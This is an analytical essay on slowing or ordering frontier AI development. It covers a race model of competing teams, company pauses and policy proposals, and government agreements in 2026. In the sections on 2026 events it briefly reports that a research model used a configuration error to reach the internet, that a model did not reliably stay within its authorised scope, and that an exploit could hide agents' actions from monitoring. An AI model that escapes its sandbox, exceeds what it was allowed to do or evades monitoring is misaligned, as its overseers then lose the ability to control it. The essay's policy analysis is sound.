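In 2025, Illinois legislators were considering a bill that, as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, would require companies to publish protocols for the most severe risks and undergo an independent audit every year. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own protocol, but a company can pass the audit while causing a harm that the protocol omits. The European duty to search for further risks handles such omissions better, but a company can search carelessly. An auditor might catch that, so the two approaches would work best together.

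A government can also choose triggers that do not depend on a specific danger. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that governments reassess their plans when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They warn that companies may not want to measure this automation on their own, because competitors or regulators could use the figures against them.

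### Whether people can leave a technology unbuilt

A rule that delays a capability achieves little if someone else builds it right away. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom states a "technological completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Some historical cases appear to be counterexamples. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A court sent him to prison, and few scientists have shown interest in repeating his work.

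These cases refute the claim, often made in arguments about AI, that someone will soon build anything feasible. They don't refute the weaker conjecture, because it has no deadline and somebody may yet clone a person. But human cloning and supersonic flight are not close comparisons for AI, since cloning has few potential customers and supersonic flight lost money. Biological weapons are a closer comparison because governments thought they offered a military advantage. That case is much less encouraging, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme.

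The conjecture is also compatible with changing the order of development. Even if people eventually obtain every capability, they can still obtain a vaccine before the virus it protects against. How soon a rival would build whatever a developer delays matters to that developer, as does how much safety the developer would have to give up to stay ahead.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

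A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the safety level at which no team would gain by changing its choice. The percentages come from these formulas with e set to 1 and μ set to 2. At these values, the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

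| What the teams know | Safety level, up to a maximum of 1 | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 3 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ / (ne) | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | c / (1 + e(n − 1)) | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | The leader's lead over the second team, divided by e | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Extra rivals raise the risk because they make a close race more likely, and each team has to take more chances to win. Knowing each other's capabilities can also raise the risk. Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing anything below 0.3. That would give it almost a 30% chance of a safe success, which it would prefer to losing because it sees no value in losing. To stay ahead, the leader therefore has to lower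 its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If neither team knew who was ahead, both would choose full safety, because cutting precautions would certainly make success less valuable and would only slightly improve the chance of winning.

Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces the risk with five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%. More knowledge does not always raise the risk. If e and μ are both 0.5, two teams run a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67% risk when both know everything. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither knows any capabilities.

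In every case in the table, the most capable team wins, as it would if all the teams chose full safety, so the danger they take on doesn't change who wins. An agreement that everyone could verify would remove the risk without weakening the leader's position. But the model has no government, the teams can't make agreements, and there is only one race, with no small failures to learn from. The race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities. An agreement would require them to know their rivals' precautions, which is different information, so this finding is not an argument against inspections or safety disclosures.

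Real firms have a further reason to hurry because, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they bear only part of the damage. Newer models of races treat rivals in more detail, including two from 2026 that Gan cites.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The fully informed leader in the race model behaves similarly, taking as many safety precautions as its lead allows and no more.

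In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories say that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet.

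The race model does not explain everything that followed. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back a larger run until 28 August. It stopped training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and the safety group Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

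OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September. Development continued, and by December AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. They also quote Nick Reese, a former American security official, who thinks the moment could push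 the industry to judge success as airlines do, by the absence of crashes.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The company moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will not use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training.

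*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. In Gan's illustrative scenario, stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 71% if safety research continued as usual, and to about 66% if it also got the freed computing power. Anthropic's partial delay would lower the probability by less than a full stop would.

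The 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, regardless of its dangers, so it gives testers some time to find harms that nobody has listed. Testers can notice within two weeks that a model attacks the systems around it, but they would need far longer to learn how it affects schools.

### Rules that would bind everyone

Amodei wants Congress to extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days and to let regulators block dangerous training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as companies proved their safeguards. They suggest measuring this by how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate that in different ways, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports.

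Any such rule needs something that a regulator can check. The first two columns below follow Gan.

| Rule | What a regulator must observe | Related proposal or example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | How the company classifies its computing power, and its published safety research | The AI Futures Project's 70% for customers and 25% for safety |
| Pause in capability research, with safety work continuing | That capability research stops and the computing power really goes to safety | Anthropic's six-week delay, in part |
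| Delay before a model may help with capability research | Which model the researchers use | Anthropic's 14 days; Amodei's 60 to 90 days; the AI Futures Project's nine months |
| Limit on the monthly danger | The danger itself, as outsiders assess it | The AI Futures Project's 1% per company |

The delay on research models looks easiest to enforce, because an evaluator inside the company can look up which model a team is using, but nobody knows how to measure the monthly danger.

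Companies may not be free to agree on such rules themselves, since competition law could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. A law would avoid that problem, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small companies cannot afford the fixed costs that large ones can. The race model partly supports this objection, because whoever is ahead stays ahead if everyone slows down equally. That is a reason to let an independent body set the thresholds, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

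### What governments did

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, along with models that gain access to systems in unintended ways, so most of the accord again depends on a list of named threats. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

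The companies have since accepted deadlines of 31 December for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). At the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new federal law.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims include sharing good testing practices and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.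 Days before they met, the United States had tightened its technology restrictions on China. An incident channel could reduce misunderstandings, but neither country has agreed to delay developing any AI capability.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. On that estimate, a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead, so the United States could stay ahead through a short delay without China's agreement, but not through a long one.

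### A pause after an incident and a planned order

A company that pauses after an incident repairs the fault and then resumes largely the same programme. Planning the order of development requires deciding in advance to delay one capability until another, such as a reliable way of monitoring it, is ready.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | The Hugging Face break-in | After stronger isolation and monitoring |
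| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | After OpenAI had tested and repaired its defences |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No incident; the company wanted higher standards first | In January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No incident; it applies to each new frontier model | After 14 days, with safety work allowed throughout |

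OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks to fix an embarrassing failure. Anthropic's two decisions are closer to a planned order of development, because they put safety work first by design. They are also short-term, and Anthropic can reverse them.

If Anthropic extends its delay in January while a competitor releases a stronger model, that will be good evidence that a company can keep to a planned order of development under pressure. If it resumes on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it set, and whether an independent evaluator agreed that it had met that standard, to tell whether it resumed because it had succeeded or because it was impatient.

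A government would show that it can change the order of development if its rule delayed a capability that some company was ready to build, and inspectors could confirm that the company's rivals had waited too. Forecasters could record beforehand when they expect a dangerous capability and the defence against it to arrive. If the gap between the two turned out shorter than forecast wherever the rule applied, but not elsewhere, the rule would have changed the order.
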